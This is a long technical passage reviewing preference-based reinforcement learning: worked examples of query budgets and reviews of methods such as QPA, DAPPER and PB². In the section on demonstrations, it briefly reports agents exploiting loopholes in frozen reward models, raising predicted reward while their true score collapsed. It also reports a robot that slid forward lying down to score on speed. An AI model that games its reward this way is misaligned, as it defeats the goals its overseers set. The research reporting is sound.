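Some methods recommend a good policy before learning anything from the user. On PotholeWorld, the champion rule RDPS started well and hardly improved. On ICPL's cabinet task, at least one of the 30 reward functions that a language model wrote without feedback already worked. Whether more queries are worthwhile in such cases depends partly on why the first guess was good.

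A good first guess may have been luck. A program that picks a policy at random sometimes picks a good one, but its next pick will probably be worse. The candidate set may also happen to suit the user. If nearly all the trees in a set are shallow, almost any of them will please someone who likes shallow trees, but few will please someone who wants the highest possible reward. Or the guess may rest on prior knowledge, such as demonstrations of the task or answers from earlier users with similar tastes. Of these three explanations, only prior knowledge gives a reason to expect a good first guess for the next user.

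RDPS probably started strong because its initial trees suited most of the simulated users. Luck can't explain the result, because Milani and colleagues averaged it over 105 runs. On the cabinet task, the language model's knowledge of robots probably explains most of the early success.

### A quarter circle of policies

A small invented example shows when further answers overtake a first guess. Suppose every policy is a point on a quarter circle, at an angle $\phi$ between 0° and 90°, with features $(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$. The first feature might be speed and the second comfort, so the policy at 0° offers only speed and the one at 90° only comfort. The user's weights are $(\cos\phi^*, \sin\phi^*)$, which makes the utility of a policy $\cos(\phi-\phi^*)$. The ideal policy is at $\phi^*$ and has utility 1, so any other policy loses

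$$1-\cos(\phi-\phi^*).$$

Small errors are cheap. A policy 10° from the ideal loses 0.015, one 20° away loses 0.060, and one 45° away loses 0.293.

In a noiseless query, the user picks whichever of two policies is closer to the ideal. The answer shows which side of the halfway angle the ideal is on, so a well-chosen query halves the range of possible ideals. The program then generates the policy in the middle of the remaining range. After $q$ queries, that policy is at most $45°/2^q$ from the ideal.

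| Queries | Remaining range | Largest error | Largest loss | Average loss, if all ideals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 45° | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 45° | 22.5° | 0.076 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 22.5° | 11.25° | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 11.25° | 5.6° | 0.005 | 0.002 |

A first guess that is 10° off loses 0.015. The generated policy beats that guess on average after two queries, but is certain to beat it only after three.

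Suppose a user's ideal is at 40° and the first guess is at 30°. The first answer narrows the range to 0°–45°, and the program generates the policy at 22.5°, which loses 0.046, three times as much as the guess. The second answer narrows the range to 22.5°–45°, and the next policy, at 33.75°, loses only 0.006. With a budget of one query, this user would have done better to keep the guess.

If the first guess is known to be at most 10° off, the program can start with a range of 20° instead of 90°, which saves $\log_2(90/20)$, or about 2.2, queries. One query then leaves an error of at most 5° and a loss of at most 0.004. A guess that is equally close by luck saves no queries, because without a known bound on the error the program must still start with the full 90°.

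### Three fixed candidates

Suppose the candidate set contains only the policies at 0°, 45° and 90°. A user whose ideal is at 22.5° loses 0.076 even with the best of them, however many questions they answer. The user at 40° loses only 0.004 with the policy at 45°, because it happens to be close to their ideal.

The program could instead ask all its questions about these three policies and then generate a new one. The three possible pairs have halfway angles of 22.5°, 45° and 67.5°, which divide the quarter circle into four ranges of 22.5° each. Noiseless answers can show which range contains the ideal, but not its position within that range. A new policy generated at the middle of the range may be 11.25° off, and so can still lose 0.019.

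This is worse than selecting for a quarter of all possible ideals. The user at 40°, for example, gets the generated policy at 33.75°, which loses 0.006, while the existing policy at 45° loses only 0.004. The problem was more severe on PotholeWorld, where generating only after the last query did worse than selecting.

Interleaving has no such floor, because each new policy creates new halfway angles. If the program shows the policy at 33.75° beside the one at 45°, the user at 40° picks the one at 45°, so the ideal must be between 39.4° and 45°. The next generated policy, at 42.2°, loses less than 0.001.

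Noise in the user's answers can also remove the floor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often the user picks the policy at 0° over the one at 90° depends on where the ideal is. If $\beta$ is known to be 10, ten answers to that question locate an ideal at 40° with a standard error of about 3°. This works only if the model is right and the user's repeated answers are independent.

### What delays or prevents the crossover

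More often, noise makes learning slower. With $\beta$ at 10, the user at 40° prefers the policy at 0° to the one at 90° only 77 per cent of the time. The program needs seven answers to this question to make the majority about 95 per cent reliable. Even if the program chooses pairs that are as far apart as possible, the second question needs three answers and the third needs seven. The three questions therefore take 17 answers instead of three, and the result is no longer certain.

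An imperfect search can also delay the crossover. If the search may miss its target by 5°, the policy after the third query can be 10.6° off and lose 0.017, which is still worse than the guess, so the crossover takes a fourth query. If the search may miss by 12°, the policy can lose 0.022 even when its target is exactly the ideal, so no number of answers guarantees a better policy than the guess.

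If the features leave out something the user cares about, such as the lane changes in the earlier example, the crossover may never happen. Suppose the search produces policies with extra lane changes that make them worth 0.02 less to this user. Then even a policy at exactly the right angle is worse than the first guess.

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem with a simulated robot arm. The true reward penalised harsh movements through a squared term, which the general-purpose features could not represent. With those features, preference learning was slower and produced worse final policies than with features copied from the reward. The remaining policies may have differed only in the part of the reward that the features missed. If so, more answers could not have separated them.

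### When to generate

These cases suggest generating a policy when the coverage gap is larger than the expected error of generation, which includes the losses from wrong weights and an imperfect search. This rule leans slightly towards selecting because it ignores the utility that selecting can lose through identification error.

With candidates at 0°, 45° and 90°, the user at 22.5° has a coverage gap of 0.076. Generating a policy is certain to do better than selecting one after two well-chosen queries, because its loss is then at most 0.019. The user at 40° has a gap of only 0.004, so generating is certain to do better only after four queries. The ideal policy for a user at 45° is in the set, so generating one cannot improve on it.

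The program has neither quantity in advance. Without $\phi^*$, it can't determine whether the gap is 0.076 or zero, but it can estimate both quantities as the answers come in.

One way is to keep several estimates of the user's weights, as PASTEL does, and find the best policy for each. If one estimate puts the ideal at 25° and another at 45°, the best policy for each scores 0.060 below the best possible score under the other. This difference roughly measures how much generating a policy could lose if the weights are wrong. The program can also compare the scores of the best new policy and the best old one under each estimate to roughly measure the coverage gap.

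But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. If none of them includes lane changes, they will all lead to the same unpleasant policy. The program can catch this by showing the new policy beside the *incumbent*, the best policy so far, because the user judges the policies themselves rather than their listed features. With $\beta$ at 10, a user shown a policy 0.2 worse than the incumbent rejects it 88 per cent of the time, and a majority of three answers is right 96 per cent of the time.

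Small differences are much harder to detect. If the new policy is only 0.01 better, it takes about a thousand answers to be 95 per cent sure that the majority favours it. Direct comparison can therefore help catch serious failures but is almost useless for confirming slight improvements.

A single loss to the incumbent is not a reason to stop generating policies. In the interleaving example, the policy at 33.75° lost to the one at 45°, and that answer led to a policy better than both. If new policies keep losing even though the estimates agree, the problem is probably in the search or the features, and more answers about the same features are unlikely to help. If the program keeps the incumbent as a candidate, a failed search wastes some queries but need not worsen the recommendation.

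### Starting from demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an early test of a first guess based on prior knowledge. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert playing nine Atari games, then learned from comparisons of short clips throughout training, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. In most runs, a simulated user compared the clips.

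About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations also made the comparisons more useful. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where an untrained agent rarely finds any reward, agents trained on preferences alone made no progress. In *Q\*bert*, an agent that started from demonstrations did better with about 1,100 comparisons than one without demonstrations did with 6,800. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

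Two games show what can go wrong with this approach. In *Private Eye*, imitation was already hard to beat, and preference feedback made the agent much worse. This did not happen when Ibarz and colleagues added automatic answers that preferred the expert's clips to the agent's. In *Enduro*, the expert played poorly, averaging 641, and the demonstrations lowered the agent's score. Agents trained on 6,800 answers without demonstrations scored about 1,600, while those that used demonstrations for both imitation and automatic answers scored about 1,200.

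Ibarz and colleagues also tried gradually removing the part of the training that keeps the agent close to the expert. Scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. How long to keep a first guess therefore depends on how good it is, and no single schedule suited all the games.

They also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, the new agents found loopholes, so their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed. The loopholes persisted only when feedback had stopped. This is further evidence for interleaving feedback with training, from a larger test than the *Pong* experiment by Christiano and colleagues.

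### How closely to stay to the demonstrations

Macuglia and colleagues studied the same two-stage approach mathematically. Their method, BRIDGE, first learns a policy by imitation and then considers only policies that behave similarly to it. In the quarter-circle example, this amounts to searching an arc around the first guess. The radius of the region shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With $T$ queries, the cumulative regret grows no faster than about

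$$\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log(1+T/n)}+\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\gamma}},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that it visits at all. For a fixed number of queries, the bound falls towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy. When they don't, extra demonstrations may add little. In a small grid world, ten perfect demonstrations ruled out almost none of the possible policies, but only 29 per cent remained after 80 and 8 per cent after 1,000. When a tenth of the expert's actions were random, 66 per cent remained after 1,000 demonstrations, and when a fifth were random, 95 per cent remained.

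On four simulated tasks, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than either imitation or preference learning alone. In these experiments, it built its list of policies before the first query, so it selected from a set centred on the first guess. On the robot-arm task, narrowing the set helped up to a point, but narrowing it further excluded the best policies and left regret that no answers could remove. The same happens on the quarter circle if the guess is 10° off and the program searches only 5° either side of it, so that the best policy it can reach loses 0.004.

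A first guess can also be right about some features and wrong about others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee, carefully keeping the cup away from a laptop but giving little thought to how close it comes to people. A learner that relies on the whole demonstration may infer that distance from people doesn't matter, and then have to use its early queries to correct that mistake.

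The method keeps what the demonstrations taught about the laptop, treats the weight on distance from people as unknown, and assumes irrelevant objects have weights near zero. It earned an average of 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard approach after five queries and 11.3 per cent more after ten, across 20 simulated set-ups. However, if the method wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and starts from a worse guess.

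In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point also improved the learned reward. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about helped further. But Merker and colleagues gave the program the true list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the program could identify them from a real person's demonstrations.

More preference training does not always improve on the starting policy. In one experiment in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026), training a robot policy on preferences without demonstrations raised its score on two tasks, from 42.7 to 64.7 and from 39.3 to 51.3, but lowered it on a third, from 44.0 to 32.7. With 40 demonstrations, the score on the third task rose to 95.3. A program generated the preferences, so human fatigue or carelessness did not cause the drop.

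### Starting from earlier tasks or earlier users

Prior knowledge can also come from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on ten earlier tasks for a simulated robot arm, then adapted it to new ones such as closing a window. They chose the model's initial parameters $\psi$ to make

$$\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

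as small as possible, where $D_i$ holds the answers for earlier task $i$, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The expression inside the brackets is the model after one step of learning on task $i$. The training therefore looks for a starting point from which a few answers produce a good model, even if the starting point itself predicts none of the tasks well.

With simulated answers, this method generally matched PEBBLE, which starts without prior tasks, while using a twentieth as many queries. After each batch of answers, it reset the model to its original starting point and retrained it on all the answers so far. A version that kept updating the model without resetting it did worse. One reason may be that early answers concern clumsy policies, and repeated updates can move the model far from its starting point before better policies appear.

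The starting point can also hinder learning. When real people trained a robot to close a door, the pretrained model encouraged it to grasp the handle first. PEBBLE made progress on this task, probably because slamming the arm into the door also works. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to do better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they did not test this.

Training on a few answers can also erase what the model had already learned. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) started with a simulated robot that could close a drawer, then used 200 simulated answers to teach it to do so from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high rewards to only a narrow range of behaviour. A robot trained on it avoided the left side but could fail to close the drawer, for instance by pushing on the table. In terms of the quarter circle, the answers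 corrected the angle but damaged a part of the utility that no query had covered.

FLoRA reduces this risk by leaving the original model unchanged and learning a small correction to it. A layer with weight matrix $W$ uses $W+BA$ after adaptation, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a correction of rank 16 has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. Having fewer numbers to adjust makes it harder to fit a few answers while making the rest of the model's behavior worse. The method often needed fewer than 100 preferences, but a program supplied the answers, even in the tests on real robots.

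Other recent work applies what was learned from earlier users to new ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a model that learns shared features from many users, then fits a new user's weights by logistic regression on a few dozen ranked pairs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the approach of Hejna and Sadigh to people who use language models, treating each user as a task. Both methods can work for someone whose exact tastes never appeared in the training data, but they depend on earlier users having cared about the same kinds of things.

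### When to ask nothing

Answering queries takes time, so it may be best to ask none. In the quarter-circle example, three queries reduce the loss from 0.015 to at most 0.005. They are certain to be worthwhile only if answering each one counts as a loss of less than about 0.0035 on the same scale.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analyse this trade-off for an assistant that writes an email or plans a trip. Each request leaves $n$ yes-or-no details open. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each person departs from their group's taste on any given detail with probability $p$. The assistant knows these patterns but not which group the user is in. It can ask about $k$ of the details and must guess the rest. The user's utility is

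$$n-k-B,$$

where $B$ is the number of wrong guesses, so one question costs as much as one wrong detail.

The simplest case is $p=0$, in which everyone follows their group exactly and one answer reveals all the other details. If 90 per cent of users belong to the larger group, an assistant that guesses the majority taste gets $0.1n$ details wrong on average. One question removes all these errors but counts as much as one wrong detail, so asking is worthwhile only when more than ten details are open. With two equal groups, guessing gets half the details wrong on average, and asking is worthwhile when more than two are open.

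When $p$ is close to one half, one answer reveals almost nothing about the other details. Guessing is then better than asking, even if the assistant has no idea which group the user is in. Park and colleagues prove that, for two equal groups and more than two details, asking one question is best for some values of $p$ and asking none is best for others. Guessing can be the better choice when a large majority of users share a taste, when only a few details are open, or when individuals are unpredictable.

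They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting only each person's top two as liked. A simulated assistant asked about some kinds and guessed the others. Each question reduced utility by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Asking one or two questions gave lower average utility than asking none, as one query did in the quarter-circle example. Asking became worthwhile only from the third question, and four questions gave the highest average utility.

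These questions ask directly about one feature at a time, so the exact numbers don't apply to comparisons between policies. The assistant also knows how tastes are distributed across the population, which is strong prior knowledge.

Even when this knowledge is accurate, the guess can be very bad for some users. With $p=0$ and a 90 per cent majority, an assistant that asks nothing gets every detail right for nine users in ten and every detail wrong for the tenth. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the sushi calculation, giving more weight to the users who fared worst. As they increased that weight, the best number of questions rose from four to nine and then to all ten.

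## How many queries are needed, and which pairs are worth asking about

In the quarter-circle example, the first noiseless answer reduced the average loss by 0.074, the second by 0.020 and the third by 0.004. Each answer halves the remaining range, and the loss grows with the square of the angle, so each answer removes about three quarters of the remaining loss.

Early answers rule out preferences that are badly wrong, such as "only speed matters", which could lead to a much worse policy. Later answers separate policies that the user values almost equally, so they improve the final choice only slightly. People also answer these comparisons least reliably. With $\beta$ at 10, the user picks a policy that is 0.01 better only 52 per cent of the time.

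Suppose a program repeatedly asks the user whose ideal is at 40° to compare the policies at 0° and 90°, and estimates the ideal from how often the user prefers each one. After $T$ answers, the standard error of that estimate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the expected loss is proportional to $1/T$. The loss is about 0.0014 after 10 answers, 0.0007 after 20 and 0.0004 after 40. Doubling the number of answers halves the loss, but reduces it by a smaller amount each time.

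Experiments with simulated robots show a similar pattern, with one important exception. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-legged robot to walk using a method called QPA. It scored 672 with 60 answers, 803 with 100 and 862 with 150, compared with 949 for a robot trained on the true reward. That is 3.3 points per answer between 60 and 100 answers and 1.2 between 100 and 150. (Scores varied by about 130 between runs, and there were only five runs, so the slowdown could be chance.)

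On a harder task, making a humanoid stand, the same method scored 79 with 5,000 answers and 467 with 10,000, compared with 503 for training on the true reward. The second 5,000 answers raised the score far more than the first 5,000. Returns can rise before they diminish, so slow early progress is not good evidence that more answers won't help.

### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Most early experiments used simulated users that always preferred the clip with more reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable ones, which they call teachers:

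| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Stoc | follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$ |
| Mistake | picks the better clip, but reverses 10 per cent of its answers at random |
| Skip | gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | declares a tie if the two clips earn similar rewards |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of each clip |

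The Myopic teacher multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for every step between that step and the end of the clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip account for about 65 per cent of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues allowed between 500 and 2,000 queries for two walking robots, and 10,000 or 20,000 for a robot arm that had to press a button or sweep an object into place. They tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which Yu and colleagues later compared with ICPL. Both methods worked fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, ties and skipped queries led to better results than the Oracle's answers.

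Wrong answers were therefore more harmful than missing ones. Lee and colleagues tried to protect PEBBLE with Christiano and colleagues' correction, which assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, but it helped only marginally. Half of random answers are right by chance, so the correction allows for only 5 per cent wrong answers, while the Mistake teacher gives 10 per cent.

### Asking early or late

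*B-Pref* also tested whether a program should ask more of its queries early or late in training. One schedule started with twice as many queries per session as a uniform schedule and then decreased the number, while another started with half as many and then increased it. The total number of queries was the same. In most tasks, neither did much better than the uniform schedule.

These schedules moved only part of the budget. Asking all the queries before training is a much larger change, and it led to the endless rallies in *Pong*. The later experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that stopping too soon can also be harmful. On two tasks with a four-legged robot, QPA at first learned faster than a standard algorithm with access to the true reward, but it stalled after the last answer. When the simulated user kept answering until the end of training, QPA often stayed ahead for longer, and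 on one of these tasks it finished with a higher score. But that user also gave more answers in total, so timing may explain only part of the gain.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

A program can also need fewer queries if it chooses better pairs. The usual approach, *uncertainty sampling*, is to ask about the pairs whose answers the preference model predicts with the least confidence. PEBBLE stores everything the robot has done in a *replay buffer*, draws many random pairs of clips from it, and predicts the answer to each pair with three reward networks. It then asks about the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

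If the networks give clip 1 a 20, 50 and 90 per cent chance of winning, at least two of them are badly wrong, and the answer will help correct them. If all three predict 50 per cent, they rate the clips about equal, and the answer will probably change their predictions little. Some programs use only one network and ask about pairs with a prediction near 50 per cent. This takes less computation, but it can't distinguish a true tie from a pair whose outcome the network hasn't yet learned to predict.

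Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing pairs for the four-legged robot. Both kinds of uncertainty sampling did better than random choice. Choosing pairs to cover the widest range of situations did no better than random and took more computation. The uncertain pairs included more ties, yet the robots trained on them walked better, probably because the remaining answers were very informative.

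In other studies, choosing which pairs to ask about has helped little or not at all. Christiano and colleagues found that asking about disagreements made some results worse, and in PASTEL, random pairs worked about as well as chosen ones.

The quarter circle shows one reason why uncertainty alone is not enough for choosing pairs. Suppose the program's best estimate of the ideal is 45°. The predicted chance of the user preferring either policy is then 50 per cent, both for the pair at 0° and 90° and for the pair at 40° and 50°. Uncertainty sampling with one model therefore rates the two pairs equally. But if the ideal is really at 40°, the user picks the better policy 77 per cent of the time from the wide pair and only 54 per cent of the time from the narrow one, and an answer about the wide pair carries about 46 times as much information about the angle.

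### Queries that do not help the current policy

Hu and colleagues give another explanation for the disappointing results. A replay buffer contains clips from every stage of training, including the robot's earliest stumbles. The three networks may predict very different rewards for a clip in which the robot lies on its back, and a person's answer about that clip would improve the reward model as a whole. But if the robot no longer falls over, that answer does little to improve the way it walks.

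They call this *query-policy misalignment*. To check that it occurs, they calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each clip PEBBLE chose. The probabilities were low on all three tasks they examined.

QPA draws its queries at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and needs only one reward network. It also takes half of the experience used to train the policy from recent trajectories, and it turns each answer into 20 training examples by cutting shorter pieces out of the two clips.

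| Task | Simulated answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

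QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report. Several of the gaps, including the one between QPA and PEBBLE on the door task, are small compared with the variation between runs. The gap on the walking task is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

To separate the effects of QPA's changes, Hu and colleagues added just one of them, the recent queries, to PEBBLE. This considerably improved PEBBLE's performance on three tasks. QPA performed worse when they made it draw 20 or 50 per cent of its queries from the whole buffer.

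They also ran a small test with 100 answers from two of the researchers, who compared clips of the running cheetah. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The robot trained on simulated answers sometimes rolled over, while the one trained on human answers ran more naturally. The simulated user scored clips only by forward speed, so, unlike the researchers, it ranked a robot that slid forward lying down above one that stood still.

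Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, on average, in the situations that the current policy meets. Then the error in the estimated value of an action is on average at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and $\alpha$ is the error in summing the learned rewards over time. The experiments use $\gamma=0.99$, which makes the bound $100\varepsilon+\alpha$.

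The bound explains why accuracy matters in the situations the current policy leads to. It does not cover the situations a better policy would lead to, and the program needs some information about those to find that policy. If a robot only shuffles, comparing one shuffle with another may never reveal that the person would prefer it to trot.

### When people cannot choose between two clips

Recent clips from a single policy also tend to look alike. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of recent trajectories from ten to five, the queries matched the current policy more closely, but the results did not always improve, possibly because the pairs had become too similar to be informative.

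In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how well people handle such pairs. They showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot, beside a reference video of the target posture. The robots differed in body height and tilt. Participants picked the video closer to the reference or answered "can't decide".

The researchers scored each robot on its distance from the target posture, and measured the difficulty of a pair by the difference between the two scores. When the difference was smallest, people answered "can't decide" about 60 per cent of the time. When it exceeded 0.4, they could always decide. A difference of 0.42 separates a robot in the target posture from one that stands 16 cm too high and tilts by 4 degrees, so people may sometimes be undecided even when a fault is fairly visible. When people did choose, they were right more than 80 per cent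 of the time at every level of difficulty.

A pair can be hard to judge even if the two videos look very different. A robot that stands 8 cm too low is easy to tell apart from one that stands 8 cm too high, but both are equally far from the target, so neither is clearly better. A program that selects pairs only by how different the videos look will still produce many like this.

### Comparing separately trained policies

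DAPPER, which Kadokawa and colleagues built to avoid such pairs, trains a new policy from scratch after every ten queries. The person then compares it with earlier policies. A policy trained further from the previous one usually behaves similarly, whereas one trained from scratch can end up with a very different gait.

In DAPPER, a separate network learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could choose between two policies. When DAPPER trains the next policy, this prediction makes up 60 per cent of the reward and the learned preference the other 40 per cent. The new policy is therefore likely to be good and clearly better or worse than its predecessors.

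Kadokawa and colleagues tested DAPPER with a simulated user that could not choose between two options when the difference between them was below a threshold. DAPPER reached the target posture with about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods, but still needed hundreds. With the threshold at 0.4, a single-policy method did not reach the target within 2,000 queries. Without the reward for options that are easy to judge, DAPPER needed over three times as many queries.

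The network also influences which earlier policy appears in each query, but this probably contributed little. DAPPER weights each earlier policy by $e^{\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the predicted probability that a person can decide and $\alpha$ is 0.001 in the main experiments. The weights therefore differ by at most 0.1 per cent, so the choice is practically random. DAPPER's advantage seems to come from producing different policies rather than from how it chooses among them, which agrees with the PASTEL ablation.

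A machine judge also answered more reliably when the pairs were easier to compare. Kadokawa and colleagues replaced the simulated user with OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared still frames from the videos. It could not decide on 47 per cent of the pairs from a single policy and was right on 62 per cent of the rest. With DAPPER's pairs, it could not decide on 24 per cent and was right on 85 per cent of the rest.

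With DAPPER, a person needs about 70 seconds to answer ten queries, and the computer then takes 12 to 13 minutes to train the next policy. On a task with two features, DAPPER still reached the target in about half the total time of the fastest single-policy version, because it needed so few rounds. However, DAPPER eventually failed too when the thresholds were larger than the study of human participants suggested, and Kadokawa and colleagues expect people to find more pairs undecidable when there are more features to consider.

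### Keeping a population of policies

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three policies at the same time and compares clips from all of them. One policy, the anchor, maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for visiting states that reveal which policy is acting. A network calculates the bonus by predicting, from a single state, which of the three policies produced it. A policy receives the bonus only while its learned reward is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, so that it isn't rewarded just for behaving unusually.

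After each round of answers, the other two policies restart as copies of the anchor, and the bonus stops for a while so that all three can adapt to the new reward model.

With a perfect simulated user, PB² did about as well as QPA on the walking and running tasks. Driss and colleagues then made the user answer at random whenever the two clips' rewards were within 10 per cent of each other. On the walking task with 100 answers, PB² scored about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. The random answers lowered PB²'s score much less than those of the other methods, which asked about pairs that were more alike.

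Some of this damage may be avoidable without a population. Driss and colleagues base their unreliable user on the Equal teacher in *B-Pref*, but their user picks a random winner when the Equal teacher would declare a tie. Declared ties did no harm on Lee and colleagues' four-legged robot. A "can't decide" button might therefore protect QPA from many of the random answers, though the person would still spend time on pairs without a winner.

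PB² also provides evidence against a common form of uncertainty sampling. Driss and colleagues tested a population without the bonus, in which each policy maximised the output of a different reward network. The networks soon became so similar that the policies behaved alike, and the population did no better than QPA. If the networks' predictions converge long before they are accurate, the disagreement between them is a poor measure of what the program still has to learn.

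### Recent queries or varied queries?

QPA improves results by keeping queries close to the robot's current behavior, while DAPPER and PB² do so by making the two sides of each query different. These aims are partly compatible. PB² is built on QPA's program and also takes its clips from recent trajectories, but it draws them from three current policies. The old clips that harmed QPA came mostly from a less capable version of the same policy. DAPPER compares its new policy with old ones, but it trained each old policy to completion, and one side of every query is current.

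The right balance probably changes during learning. Driss and colleagues tested very small query budgets on two tasks: crossing an open square and navigating a maze. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Simulated answers | PEBBLE (whole history) | QPA (recent clips) | PB² (three policies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | −324 | −406 | −211 |
| Square | 6 | −156 | −285 | −141 |
| Square | 8 | −196 | −235 | −179 |
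| Square | 10 | −165 | −112 | −127 |
| Maze | 8 | 33 | 31 | 19 |
| Maze | 12 | 81 | 64 | 85 |
| Maze | 16 | 91 | 116 | 132 |
| Maze | 20 | 98 | 111 | 146 |

On both tasks, PEBBLE did better than QPA with the smallest budgets and worse with the larger ones. This fits the idea that broad questions are best when the program has learned almost nothing, and questions about its current behaviour are best once it has learned roughly what to do. But each figure is an average of only five runs that varied widely, and Hu and colleagues found that recent clips worked better with just eight answers on a similar task.

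PB² only partly fits a division by stages. On the square, its advantage over QPA disappeared with ten answers, but in the maze it appeared only with 12 or more. In one maze run, QPA kept exploring an upper corner that its early answers had favoured. PB² began in the same corner, but after 12 answers one of its policies had found a better route, and after 16 all three were using it. Variety can therefore also help later, when a single policy has settled on the wrong solution.

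How reliably the person answers seems to matter at least as much as the stage. Adding variety to QPA gained little on the walking tasks when the simulated user answered perfectly, but it nearly doubled the score on one of them when the user answered near-ties at random.

### Choosing from a fixed pool of pairs or making new ones

Both approaches so far produce new behaviour for the queries. A program could instead prepare a large pool of pairs and choose the best ones to ask about. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) tests both strategies for learning the objective used in *model predictive control* from comparisons of trajectories. This control method plans a short way ahead at every step and chooses the action that minimises the objective. Earlier work by the same group needed hundreds of queries to outperform the controllers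 that supplied the trajectories.

The pool-based strategy gives each pair a score

$$a = U\,(D_p + d).$$

Here $U$ is the uncertainty, which is highest when the predicted chance of winning is 50 per cent. $D_p$ is the distance from the pair to the most similar pair the person has already judged, and $d$ is the distance between the pair's two trajectories.

The score includes $d$ because two nearly identical trajectories always have a predicted chance near 50 per cent, however good the model is. Suppose one pair has $U=0.5$, $D_p=2$ and $d=0$, and another has $U=0.4$, $D_p=2$ and $d=3$. Without $d$, the pairs score 1.0 and 0.8, so the program asks about two identical trajectories. With $d$, they score 1.0 and 2.0, so it asks about the second pair, which is more useful.

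The alternative, called *query synthesis*, creates a pair for each question. The program picks a starting state far from earlier ones and runs two controllers from there, the current one and another drawn at random from a collection. The person compares the two trajectories, the program updates the objective, and the new controller joins the collection. This method doesn't calculate uncertainty. Like DAPPER, it compares current behaviour with something different.

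In simulations of a system of oscillating masses, both strategies produced behaviour closer to the preferences than random pairs did, with fewer queries.

Both strategies also *generate* a policy, because the final controller minimises a newly learned objective and need not be among those that produced the pool. But with a fixed pool, the person never sees what the learned controller does. The pool-based strategy therefore has the same weakness as the version of PASTEL that asked all its questions about the initial trees if the learned controller behaves in ways that nothing in the pool did. Query synthesis shows the current controller in every query, so the person has a chance to reject it.

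### How the error depends on queries and features

A short calculation gives the number of answers a linear preference model needs. It uses *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. The variance of a good estimate is approximately the inverse of the total information. This calculation and those in the rest of the section are original.

Suppose the two options in each query are nearly tied and their feature vectors differ by a length $L$. One Bradley–Terry answer then carries information $\beta^2L^2/4$ about the weights, in the direction of that difference. If there are $d$ features and the program spreads $T$ queries evenly over them, each weight benefits from $T/d$ answers and has a variance of $4d/(\beta^2L^2T)$. Adding the variances of all $d$ weights and taking the square root gives the typical error:

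$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|\approx\frac{2d}{\beta L\sqrt T}.$$

Spreading the queries less evenly makes the error larger. With $\beta=10$, $L=1$ and true weights of total length 1, it has these values:

| Features | 40 answers | 160 answers | 640 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

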